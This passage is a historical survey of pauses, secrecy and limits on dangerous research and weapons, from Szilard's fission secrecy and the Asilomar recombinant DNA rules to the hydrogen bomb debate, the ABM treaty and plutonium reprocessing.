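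Joliot refused to join the secrecy pact. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, attributes this to a single letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart, drawing on private papers and interviews, gives a fuller explanation. A news release had wrongly implied that the Washington group had already announced the French result. Joliot's team also disliked secrecy in principle, doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and feared losing money for work on nuclear power if rivals published first. They expected copies of secret papers to reach Germany anyway, and they thought a bomb was many years off because nobody had yet seriously considered the materials that would later make one practical.

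On 22 April 1939 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed. The French refusal to withhold results was enough to undo an arrangement that most of the others had accepted. The plan also asked each laboratory to give up credit indefinitely, a weakness that Joliot's colleagues did not mention. Nobody could ever be certain that publication was harmless, and no experiment or device would have led to the papers' release.

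The second attempt at secrecy went better. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and that spring he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a student of Fermi's, to hold back his thesis. The US government's uranium committee declined to impose rules and left censorship to the physicists. Then Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, finally took Szilard's side. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement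 might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step on the way to plutonium without seeing what it meant for a bomb. Protests over the paper helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, to set up a general review. Journal editors sent him doubtful papers, and a committee of physicists decided which to withhold. In proposing the plan, Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. According to Smyth, the system was wholly voluntary and very successful, though war work soon took up most physicists and few papers were left to review. It had advantages over the 1939 plan because a handful of American editors could run it, it began as France was falling to Germany, and it offered authors the prospect of eventual credit. According to APS News (2024), the *Physical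 Review* received a statement in the spring of 1946 that the army wished to release useful information where national security allowed.

The effect of the secrecy is hard to judge. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but they may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

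Removing every paper on a busy subject also shows attentive readers that the subject matters. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov looked through foreign journals for work on fission and, according to the Linda Hall Library, found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published anything for two years. He concluded that they must be working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The letter alone would probably not have been decisive, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books. Soviet spies had also obtained a secret British report that a bomb was feasible, and the Soviet project stayed small until Hiroshima. Breit's committee did let some innocuous papers through, but apparently not enough to keep Flerov from noticing the gap.

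Szilard wanted this secrecy to keep Germany from getting the bomb first. He hoped to change who would have nuclear weapons, and none of the secrecy was meant to give anyone time to build a defence against them beforehand.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, forming recombinant DNA, and put it into a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut. Some researchers worried that a bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

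In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a 2025 history, describes these as giving bacteria resistance genes of a type they did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Berg and his colleagues also advised caution with animal DNA in general and called for an international meeting. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to develop gene cloning. By most accounts researchers kept to the pause, and Johnson, a scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly, recalled that his organisation also halted work until the meeting took place.

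The pause was short. In February 1975, scientists held a planned meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end it. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) records their conclusion that most of the work should go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk.

The participants had two kinds of containment in mind. Physical containment uses filters, safety cabinets and airlocks to keep an organism in the lab. Biological containment makes the organism unable to survive outside it. The statement called biological barriers the most significant contribution to limiting the spread of recombinant DNA, and combined them with physical barriers at four levels of containment.

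| Level of risk | Examples of experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, lower air pressure inside the room, and weakened hosts and vectors |
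| High | Work that could produce a severely dangerous organism | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust, and rigorously tested hosts and vectors |
| Deferred | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins; cultures above 10 litres that could make harmful products | No experiments with the containment then available |

A vector is the plasmid or virus that carries the new DNA into the host. The participants called these levels provisional and expected to raise or lower them. Suitable weakened organisms for the moderate and high levels were still being developed, so researchers who wanted to do experiments at those levels had to wait for this safeguard and had a strong reason to help develop it.

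Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reports that the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed at Asilomar turning the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a mutant that would quickly destroy itself outside the laboratory, and volunteered to build it. His group produced a strain called chi 1776. According to *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*, it cannot grow unless someone supplies it with diaminopimelic acid, which *E. coli* needs for its cell wall, and with thymine or thymidine, which it needs to make DNA. Alexander, Alexander and Curtiss later showed in *Bactericidal activity of human serum against Escherichia coli chi1776* (1980) that blood serum from both healthy and ill people readily kills it. They tested this because laboratories that used the strain might be near hospitals full of vulnerable patients.

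The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar scheme into detailed rules, which its director issued on 23 June 1976. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) explains that the rules governed research NIH supported. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain, EK2 was a weakened strain that had passed laboratory tests, and EK3 was a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals or people. Cloning random pieces of mammalian DNA, for instance, generally required both a P3 laboratory and an EK2 host.

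The EK2 standard was a numerical limit that a laboratory could check. A later edition of the NIH guidelines states it for phages, the viruses of bacteria that researchers often use as vectors. No more than one phage particle in 100 million may perpetuate a cloned fragment under conditions designed to represent the natural environment. Some danger remains, because a concentrated stock may hold ten billion particles per millilitre, and 100 of those could still pass the fragment on. But the limit gave developers an exact target, and the director of NIH had to certify a new system before it qualified as EK2.

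Compliance with the NIH guidelines was good but imperfect. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were trying to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid called pBR322 before NIH had certified it. They said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. An oral history by the historian Sally Smith Hughes includes the episode as "Use of an Uncertified Plasmid, 1977" and reproduces the memo that certified pBR322 that July. The breach came only a few months before the approval, which suggests how impatient researchers in a competitive field can become even when a safeguard is nearly ready. The guidelines also did not bind companies that took no NIH money, although many said they would follow them.

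It was hard to find out whether recombinant DNA was dangerous without doing the experiments that people feared. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper that compares Asilomar with the ban on editing human embryos, quotes a participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who saw the analysis of hazards as locked in "concentric circles of ignorance". Containment let researchers run a risky test where a bad result would do little harm. *Molecular Cloning of Polyoma Virus DNA in Escherichia coli* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) describes an experiment that put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened bacteria in a maximum-containment laboratory. Mice that swallowed the living bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. A test of one virus in one animal could not show whether recombinant DNA in general was dangerous, but it was evidence about the kind of accident that had worried people in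 1974.

According to the National Library of Medicine, Curtiss first supported the moratorium, but later came to regard experiments with the much-studied K-12 strain of *E. coli* as harmless and urged NIH to relax its requirements. NIH relaxed them substantially in 1978 and repeatedly in the following years. Johnson attributes the worldwide relaxation to practical experience and to the influence of experts in infectious disease, containment and risk assessment. Most scientists at Asilomar had been molecular biologists, who knew more about genes than about what a microbe needs to cause an epidemic. Most experiments with K-12 are now exempt from review by biosafety committees, according to a fact sheet from the University of Utah.

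The weakened bacterium, chi 1776, was important for only a few years. Researchers found it slow and awkward to grow, and gave it up once the rules allowed. Even if the safeguard was unnecessary, nobody knew that in 1975, and finding out didn't delay research for long. The pause delayed some experiments by months, and certifying hosts delayed others by a year or two. The field then grew very quickly.

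*Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, calls the meeting's broader implications controversial. One common complaint is that the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. Another is that nearly everyone who decided how to handle the risk was a scientist with an interest in continuing the research, while the people who might catch an escaped microbe had no say.

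Berg and other participants later replied that they had only a few days and chose the urgent question they were competent to answer. Journalists attended, and their reports started a wide public debate. Weapons also had another forum, the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty among states that came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

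The reply is reasonable about the agenda of a short meeting but less reassuring about weapons, because the treaty had no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly built a very large programme that used genetic engineering. Using a feeble strain of *E. coli* protects people from accidents but not from a weapons laboratory, which will choose a robust strain. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that the organisers could have included more members of the public. In 1976 the city council halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of local residents without expertise in the field then studied the issue for several months and recommended that the work go ahead, with a few precautions beyond those of NIH. The panel largely agreed with the scientists, but its decision had a legitimacy that theirs lacked.

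### H5N1 influenza

The next well-known pause, in research on H5N1 bird flu, was set to end on a fixed date rather than when a safeguard was ready. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Critics feared that a virus might escape, or that someone might use the published method as a recipe. In December a board that advises the US government asked the journals to leave out the details.

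In January 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues announced in *Pause on Avian Flu Transmission Studies* that 39 influenza researchers would stop avian flu transmission experiments for 60 days. The pause would give the researchers time to explain the benefits of the work, and governments and other organisations time to consider how to handle it. The statement did not require any particular vaccine, type of laboratory or rule to be in place before the experiments resumed.

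Sixty days was too short for governments to reach agreement, and the pause lasted about a year. During that time the advisory board reversed its position after seeing revised papers, and both groups published in full. The World Health Organization issued guidance on laboratory safety, and several governments set conditions for permitting the research. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had set conditions. Researchers in the United States or with US funding were to wait for the US government to finish its own rules, which it did within weeks.

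The researchers seem to have complied fully with the pause. The field was small, its leaders had signed the statement, and they had good reason to fear stricter outside control if they did not comply. The pause delayed further work on how the virus spreads, but it began after the experiments that had caused the alarm, and their results were published while it was still in force. It improved the paperwork more than the protection against the virus, since research could restart without a better vaccine or a safer version of the virus. The pause did not resolve the underlying dispute, and the US government later imposed its own pauses on funding for such work.

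### Heritable embryo editing

Changes to the genes of an adult's blood cells are not passed on to children, but changes to an early embryo can be, because they reach nearly every cell, including eggs or sperm. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier to attempt such changes in embryos. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington accepted laboratory research on embryo editing but said it would be irresponsible to try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

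Scientists can measure progress on the safety condition, for example by counting unintended changes to DNA. The consensus condition is much vaguer, because the statement did not specify whose agreement was necessary or who would declare that society had reached it. Opponents of all heritable editing could read this condition as a lasting ban, while a researcher eager to proceed might cite a favourable opinion poll as evidence of consensus.

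In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which makes a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had reliable ways to keep a father's infection from reaching a child. His data suggested that the edits differed from cell to cell and did not match the natural mutation known to protect against HIV. Nearly all scientists thought that neither condition had been met. A third edited child was born later, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

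One person with ordinary laboratory skills and willing patients could break a limit that the leading scientists in the field had endorsed. This is the unilateralist's curse that Sandberg describes. The prison sentence may have deterred others, but a state imposed it, not the scientists.

People who agreed that the experiment was wrong disagreed about what should follow the births. In *Adopt a Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*, Lander, Baylis and colleagues (2019) asked governments to forbid all clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Afterwards each country could permit a particular use, but only after public notice, international consultation and a transparent assessment. Berg, who had organised the 1974 letter, also signed. The plan replaced an undefined consensus with steps that a government could complete. Others worried that a moratorium would be hard to lift, and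 preferred to set out how a first legitimate trial might go ahead.

No global moratorium followed. The third international summit, in London in 2023, said that heritable editing remained unacceptable for now. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two other organisations in the field called for a ten-year halt. Many countries forbid the procedure, and since 2015 Congress has prevented the US drug regulator from considering trials. Yet commercial interest has grown. Preventive, an American company that announced itself in 2025, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be safe, and said that it would not rush to a pregnancy. The limits on heritable editing also hinder anyone who hopes to produce more intelligent people before superintelligence arrives.

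### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some are promising medicines because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, though several researchers had set it as a long-term goal.

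In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The 38 authors included people who had worked toward mirror cells. Their main concern was the immune system, which recognises many microbes by the shape of their molecules and has to cut up proteins before it can respond fully to them. Mirror molecules might escape both steps. Animals and plants could have the same weakness, and the viruses and many of the predators that control ordinary bacteria probably couldn't attack mirror ones. A mirror bacterium would have fewer nutrients available to it, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and engineers could enable it to use others. The authors thought it might cause lethal infections in many species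 and spread irreversibly through the environment.

The scientists considered the obvious safeguards against mirror bacteria and found them inadequate. Some existing antibiotics have no handedness and might work, and chemists could make mirror versions of others, but nobody can treat all the wild plants and animals in an ecosystem. Engineers might also build mirror viruses to kill the bacteria, but these would have to keep up as the bacteria evolved and spread across the world.

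"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" also rejects the solution that had worked for recombinant DNA. A mirror bacterium could be made to depend on an artificial nutrient, much as chi 1776 does, but human error could defeat this safeguard and a malicious person could remove it. Once a first mirror bacterium existed, others could far more easily build a version without the safeguard. The paper therefore recommends that nobody create mirror life, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

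Kourilsky's puzzle is harder here, because the most direct test of the danger from mirror bacteria would require the bacteria themselves. Researchers can partly test this danger by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. If the immune system handles the molecules badly, the case against mirror bacteria would be stronger. A reassuring result would be harder to interpret, since a whole mirror cell might behave differently from its parts.

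Many scientists supported the warning. Kate Adamala, its first author, gave up her own work toward a mirror cell, and in 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss next steps. The main dispute is over how far short of a living cell research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would let chemists make long mirror proteins for medicine, but it is also among the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to make. Researchers in Ting Zhu's laboratory in Hangzhou have already made mirror enzymes that copy genetic material, and they see a mirror ribosome as a useful tool. Some chemists think the danger is too remote to justify limits on such tools. Those who would stop earlier reply that each finished component leaves less time to prevent the last step.

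"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Nobody therefore has a nearly finished product to protect, and a researcher who stops now gives up much less than Joliot would have in 1939.

### Conditions that someone can meet

The condition for recombinant DNA worked because the scientists who wanted to do the experiments could build the required safeguard themselves. NIH could test it against a published number, and a laboratory that ignored the rules risked losing its funding. The safeguard could also address the danger, because the danger was an accident, which nearly everyone involved wanted to avoid. If the Asilomar participants had instead asked for proof that the research could never help a weapons programme, that condition would still not have been met.

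A pause without a condition can be worthwhile if it leads to a decision by someone with the authority to make it. The 1974 letter did this by leading to a meeting, and the influenza pause did so to a lesser extent by giving governments time to write rules. But waiting does not by itself reduce any danger. After a ten-year halt on embryo editing, the argument in 2035 would be the same unless somebody had used the time to improve the technique and settle who decides.

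When scientists expect no adequate safeguard, the honest alternative is to refuse the work indefinitely, which requires much wider compliance. Szilard's plan failed the first time someone declined to join, and He Jiankui could go ahead without anyone's permission. The mirror-life warning has a better chance of being heeded, mainly because the work is still slow and difficult.

Bostrom's advice on nanotechnology is to restrict assemblers until there is a defence against replicators. This resembles the rule for chi 1776, a weakened strain of E. coli, but a weakened assembler would protect people only from those who agreed to use it. The people Bostrom feared most would want the full version. Enforcing the limit would mean stopping people who had never agreed to it, which scientists could not do by withholding grants or delaying papers.

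## Limits and sequences that governments chose

Unlike scientists, governments can forbid research by law, close factories and send inspectors. But a government has no more authority over a rival government than Szilard had over Joliot, so limits between states also depend on consent. Two states that distrust each other may both want a limit and still disagree about who should act first.

### Inspection or disarmament first

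In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under international control. The plan came from *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and other members of a board of consultants to the State Department. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Nations would keep only safe activities such as small research reactors. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, the existence of any other such plant would be a warning, and inspectors would not have to guess what its owners intended.

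*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended establishing control before nuclear power spread, because most of the steps that lead to a power station also lead to a bomb. A proposed international Authority would first survey and control raw materials. The sequence after that was open, and nations would negotiate when the American bomb plants, the stockpile and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos would pass to the Authority or shut down. According to the report, these dates might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked.

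The consultants had not wanted to discuss stages at all, but a supervising committee under Dean Acheson insisted, according to Wu (1972) in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. If the Americans gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviets would be stronger. Acheson saw the early stages as a test of good faith, with each new stage depending on the last. The consultants feared that a timetable would write distrust of Russia into the plan, but they agreed to add one in general terms.

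The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working and punishments for violators were in place. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized one of the proposed international Authority's plants might produce a bomb within 12 months.

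Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. A committee would meanwhile examine how to make sure everyone complied.

Each order left one side exposed. On the American timetable, the Soviet Union would open its mines and territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, might still be making more, and had no fixed date for giving them up. On the Soviet timetable, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether another country was building some. Wu notes that the Soviets admitted a second agreement, on control, might never follow the first. Truman wrote to Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

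The negotiators could not agree on what destroying a bomb meant. The Americans wanted to dismantle the mechanism and put the nuclear fuel to peaceful use under international control, because anyone who kept the fuel could build another bomb. The Soviets agreed that the fuel should be kept, but refused to discuss control of it separately from the destruction of the weapons.

The two positions did move a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cites documents from Stalin's files showing that a Soviet scientific adviser complained in October 1946 that his delegation seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But the Soviets would accept only periodic visits to declared plants, and offered almost no way to find hidden ones. On 31 December the UN's atomic commission sent the Security Council a report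 based largely on the American plan. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks continued without result until November 1949.

A better timetable might have removed one objection but probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. This is a participant's late recollection, but it fits what the Soviet Union did. Delay also suited the Soviet Union because it was behind. The American consultants expected their country's advantage to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, less than three and a half years after they reported.

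The governments did at least debate a very ambitious scheme. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) review the period in *International Control of Powerful Technology* and conclude that radical plans for international control can win broad support. In 1946 some of the supporting countries had no bomb or bomb programme to give up, so they lost little by agreeing.

### Whether to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led the US Atomic Energy Commission to ask its scientific advisers whether it should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an ordinary atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones. Its designers can make it more powerful by adding more fuel. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory during the war, led the advisers.

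The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority programme to build one. They expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and to kill civilians over hundreds of square miles, and they saw no peaceful use for it.

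The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the Super. They did not think American work on it would deter the Soviets from building one, and they argued that the existing stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet attack just as well. They also thought the United States could set an example by holding back. As a substitute for the Super, the whole committee recommended studying ways to make more atomic bomb material and developing atomic weapons for battlefield use.

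Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi attached a condition, suggesting that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to build such weapons. They thought that even without inspectors, Americans could very probably detect another country's work once it reached the test stage. A country that broke the pledge would need a test because, as the committee explained, theory alone could not show whether a design worked. The proposal therefore avoided the difficulty that had stopped the 1946 talks, since no country had to open its laboratories or give up existing weapons first.

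At the 1954 hearing that ended Oppenheimer's access to nuclear secrets, a lawyer quoted the majority's sentence, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." Asked whether this opposed only a crash programme, which is how later accounts often describe the committee's position, Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program." In the same testimony, printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said the members had told the commission that their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

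Supporters of the bomb replied that the Soviets might build it whatever Americans did, and that the United States could not risk being second. Truman agreed, and on 31 January 1950 he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, there is no evidence that Soviet leaders hesitated over their own programme. This makes it less likely that American restraint alone would have stopped them. It is weaker evidence against the plan that Fermi and Rabi proposed, because nobody ever offered Stalin the pledge.

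The idea came up again in 1952. By then Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a design that looked likely to work, and the government had scheduled a test for 1 November. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled in a memorandum, quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), that Teller had wanted to test four to six months sooner. A panel of State Department advisers asked instead whether the test should wait. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Bush and Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) among the panel's members.

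The panel proposed postponing the test and seeking an agreement that no country would test a hydrogen bomb. Its members thought this might be the last good opportunity, because a ban before the first test would keep both the United States and the Soviet Union from having a proven weapon. After the test, the Americans would have one, and the Soviets could hardly accept a ban that left them without one. A test would also spread debris from which foreign scientists might learn how the device worked. The test was scheduled for three days before a presidential election, so an outgoing president would be making an irreversible choice for his successor.

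Postponing the test would have had drawbacks for the United States, though perhaps not serious ones. The device weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon. Officials expected that even after a successful test they would need about 18 months to add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile. But a postponement would have left a large test force waiting in the Pacific, and the delay could easily have become permanent. Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, wanted officials to drop the idea of a delay and destroy any papers about it. The National Security Council refused a delay in October, and the test went ahead on schedule. It yielded about 10 megatons, roughly twice what planners had expected.

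On 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb that contained some fusion fuel and yielded about 400 kilotons, but the bomb's design could not be enlarged indefinitely. The Soviet Union first tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb, comparable in principle to the American device, on 22 November 1955.

These dates support arguments both for and against waiting. In November 1952 the Soviets were only nine months from their own test, and a ban would have required them to cancel it. Defining a hydrogen bomb in a treaty would also have been hard, since most of the 1953 device's energy came from splitting atoms. But the three-year gap between the two-stage tests suggests that the United States could have waited some months without falling behind. If the Soviets had rejected a ban or broken it, the Americans would still have had far more atomic bombs, including a design that yielded about 500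 kilotons in a test two weeks after the first hydrogen explosion. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a later review of the decision, judges that the committee's 1949 advice was basically correct.

Waiting does seem to have carried little danger, as that judgement holds, but it does not follow that Stalin would have accepted a ban. Still, the Americans had little to lose by asking him, and they would have learned something from a refusal.

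Governments eventually used the same method of verification. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive. They then observed an informal moratorium until the Soviets resumed testing in 1961. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from outside. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Both sides already had hydrogen bombs by then, so the ban reduced fallout but came too late to keep the weapon from either of them.

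### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its biological research to defence, such as vaccines and safety measures. He extended the decision to toxins the following February. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Three decades later, Bostrom likewise recommended stopping work on biological weapons while continuing work on protection.

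Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union because he reasoned that the United States was better off without a biological arsenal even if its rivals kept theirs. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, so generals had trouble planning how to use them. The United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are also much cheaper than nuclear ones, and a rich country that perfected them would be showing poorer countries how to threaten it. American trials in the 1960s had strengthened this last argument by suggesting that the weapons could work over large areas.

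The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in April 1972, turned this choice into a general ban. It forbids microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but not tons of it to fill bombs. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of a violation may complain to the Security Council, but if the accused is a permanent member, it can use its veto. Baruch had refused to accept this arrangement for atomic weapons.

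The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s, a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran laboratories and factories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the work only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

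Inspections would have been difficult because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and a country can destroy the evidence quickly. But the lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still making weapons too. They had no way to confirm Nixon's restraint, so it could not reassure them. Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose American companies and defensive work without catching a determined cheat.

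The American renunciation has lasted. The Soviet programme shows that a policy can serve one government's interests whatever others do and still fail to persuade a rival that judges its own interests differently.

### A treaty against a shield

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit defences against nuclear missiles. Kosygin was indignant that anyone should object to a country defending its people, but his government agreed to the limit five years later.

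A missile shield can make its owner more willing to strike first. Suppose two countries have 2,000 missiles each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 300. If its rival attacks without warning, the shield hardly matters, because 1,700 missiles still get through. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 1,700 of its rival's missiles, the shield can stop the remaining 300. In a crisis, the rival may therefore fire before it loses its missiles, and in calmer times it will build more of them.

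The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed in May 1972, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended areas each, with no more than 100 interceptors in each area. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. Such limited defences could not protect a whole nation. The treaty also forbade systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on moving vehicles.

Each side checked the other with its own satellites and promised not to hide anything from the other's satellites. This worked because a missile defence needs enormous radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar. The breach was serious, but the Americans discovered the radar long before it could have supported a national defence, and the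 treaty survived.

Each country also gave up rather little under the treaty. Interceptors of the time were unreliable, and an enemy could overwhelm them with decoys or extra warheads for less than the defense cost. The United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of finishing it. But the treaty did not stop attacking forces from growing. Both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile, because a companion agreement capped the number of launchers but not the number of warheads.

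The United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush wanted a defence against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, which had hardly been a concern in 1972. The treaty ended when one party came to value the forbidden technology more. Russia responded by abandoning a separate agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Supporters of the treaty had predicted roughly this reaction, although that agreement was already in trouble.

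### Deferring the plutonium economy

Used fuel from a nuclear reactor contains plutonium mixed with intensely radioactive waste, which makes the plutonium very hard to steal. Reprocessing separates the plutonium so that operators can use it as new fuel, but it can then also be used in bombs. India showed the danger in 1974, when it tested an explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

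President Gerald Ford said in 1976 that reprocessing should not go ahead unless there was good reason to think the world could overcome the risk of spreading nuclear weapons. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely. He also slowed work on breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they use, and promised research into fuel cycles that would not give countries direct access to bomb material. He hoped other countries would need less plutonium if the United States could guarantee their supply of enriched uranium.

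Carter's policy thus put safer fuel cycles ahead of a plutonium industry. But he set no test that a new fuel cycle had to pass, and an international study that ended in 1980 found no technical method that would remove the risk. He also said he would not try to impose his decision on countries such as France, Britain, West Germany and Japan, which had less fuel of their own.

Several countries went ahead with reprocessing. France expanded its plant at La Hague and reprocessed fuel for foreign customers. Britain opened a large new plant in 1994, and the Soviet Union and India continued their own work. Japan started a pilot plant in 1977 after negotiating with Carter's government, whose consent it needed because the fuel came from America. Britain alone has accumulated more than 100 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium. International inspectors count eight kilograms as enough for one bomb,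 so 100 tonnes would be enough for about 12,500 bombs.

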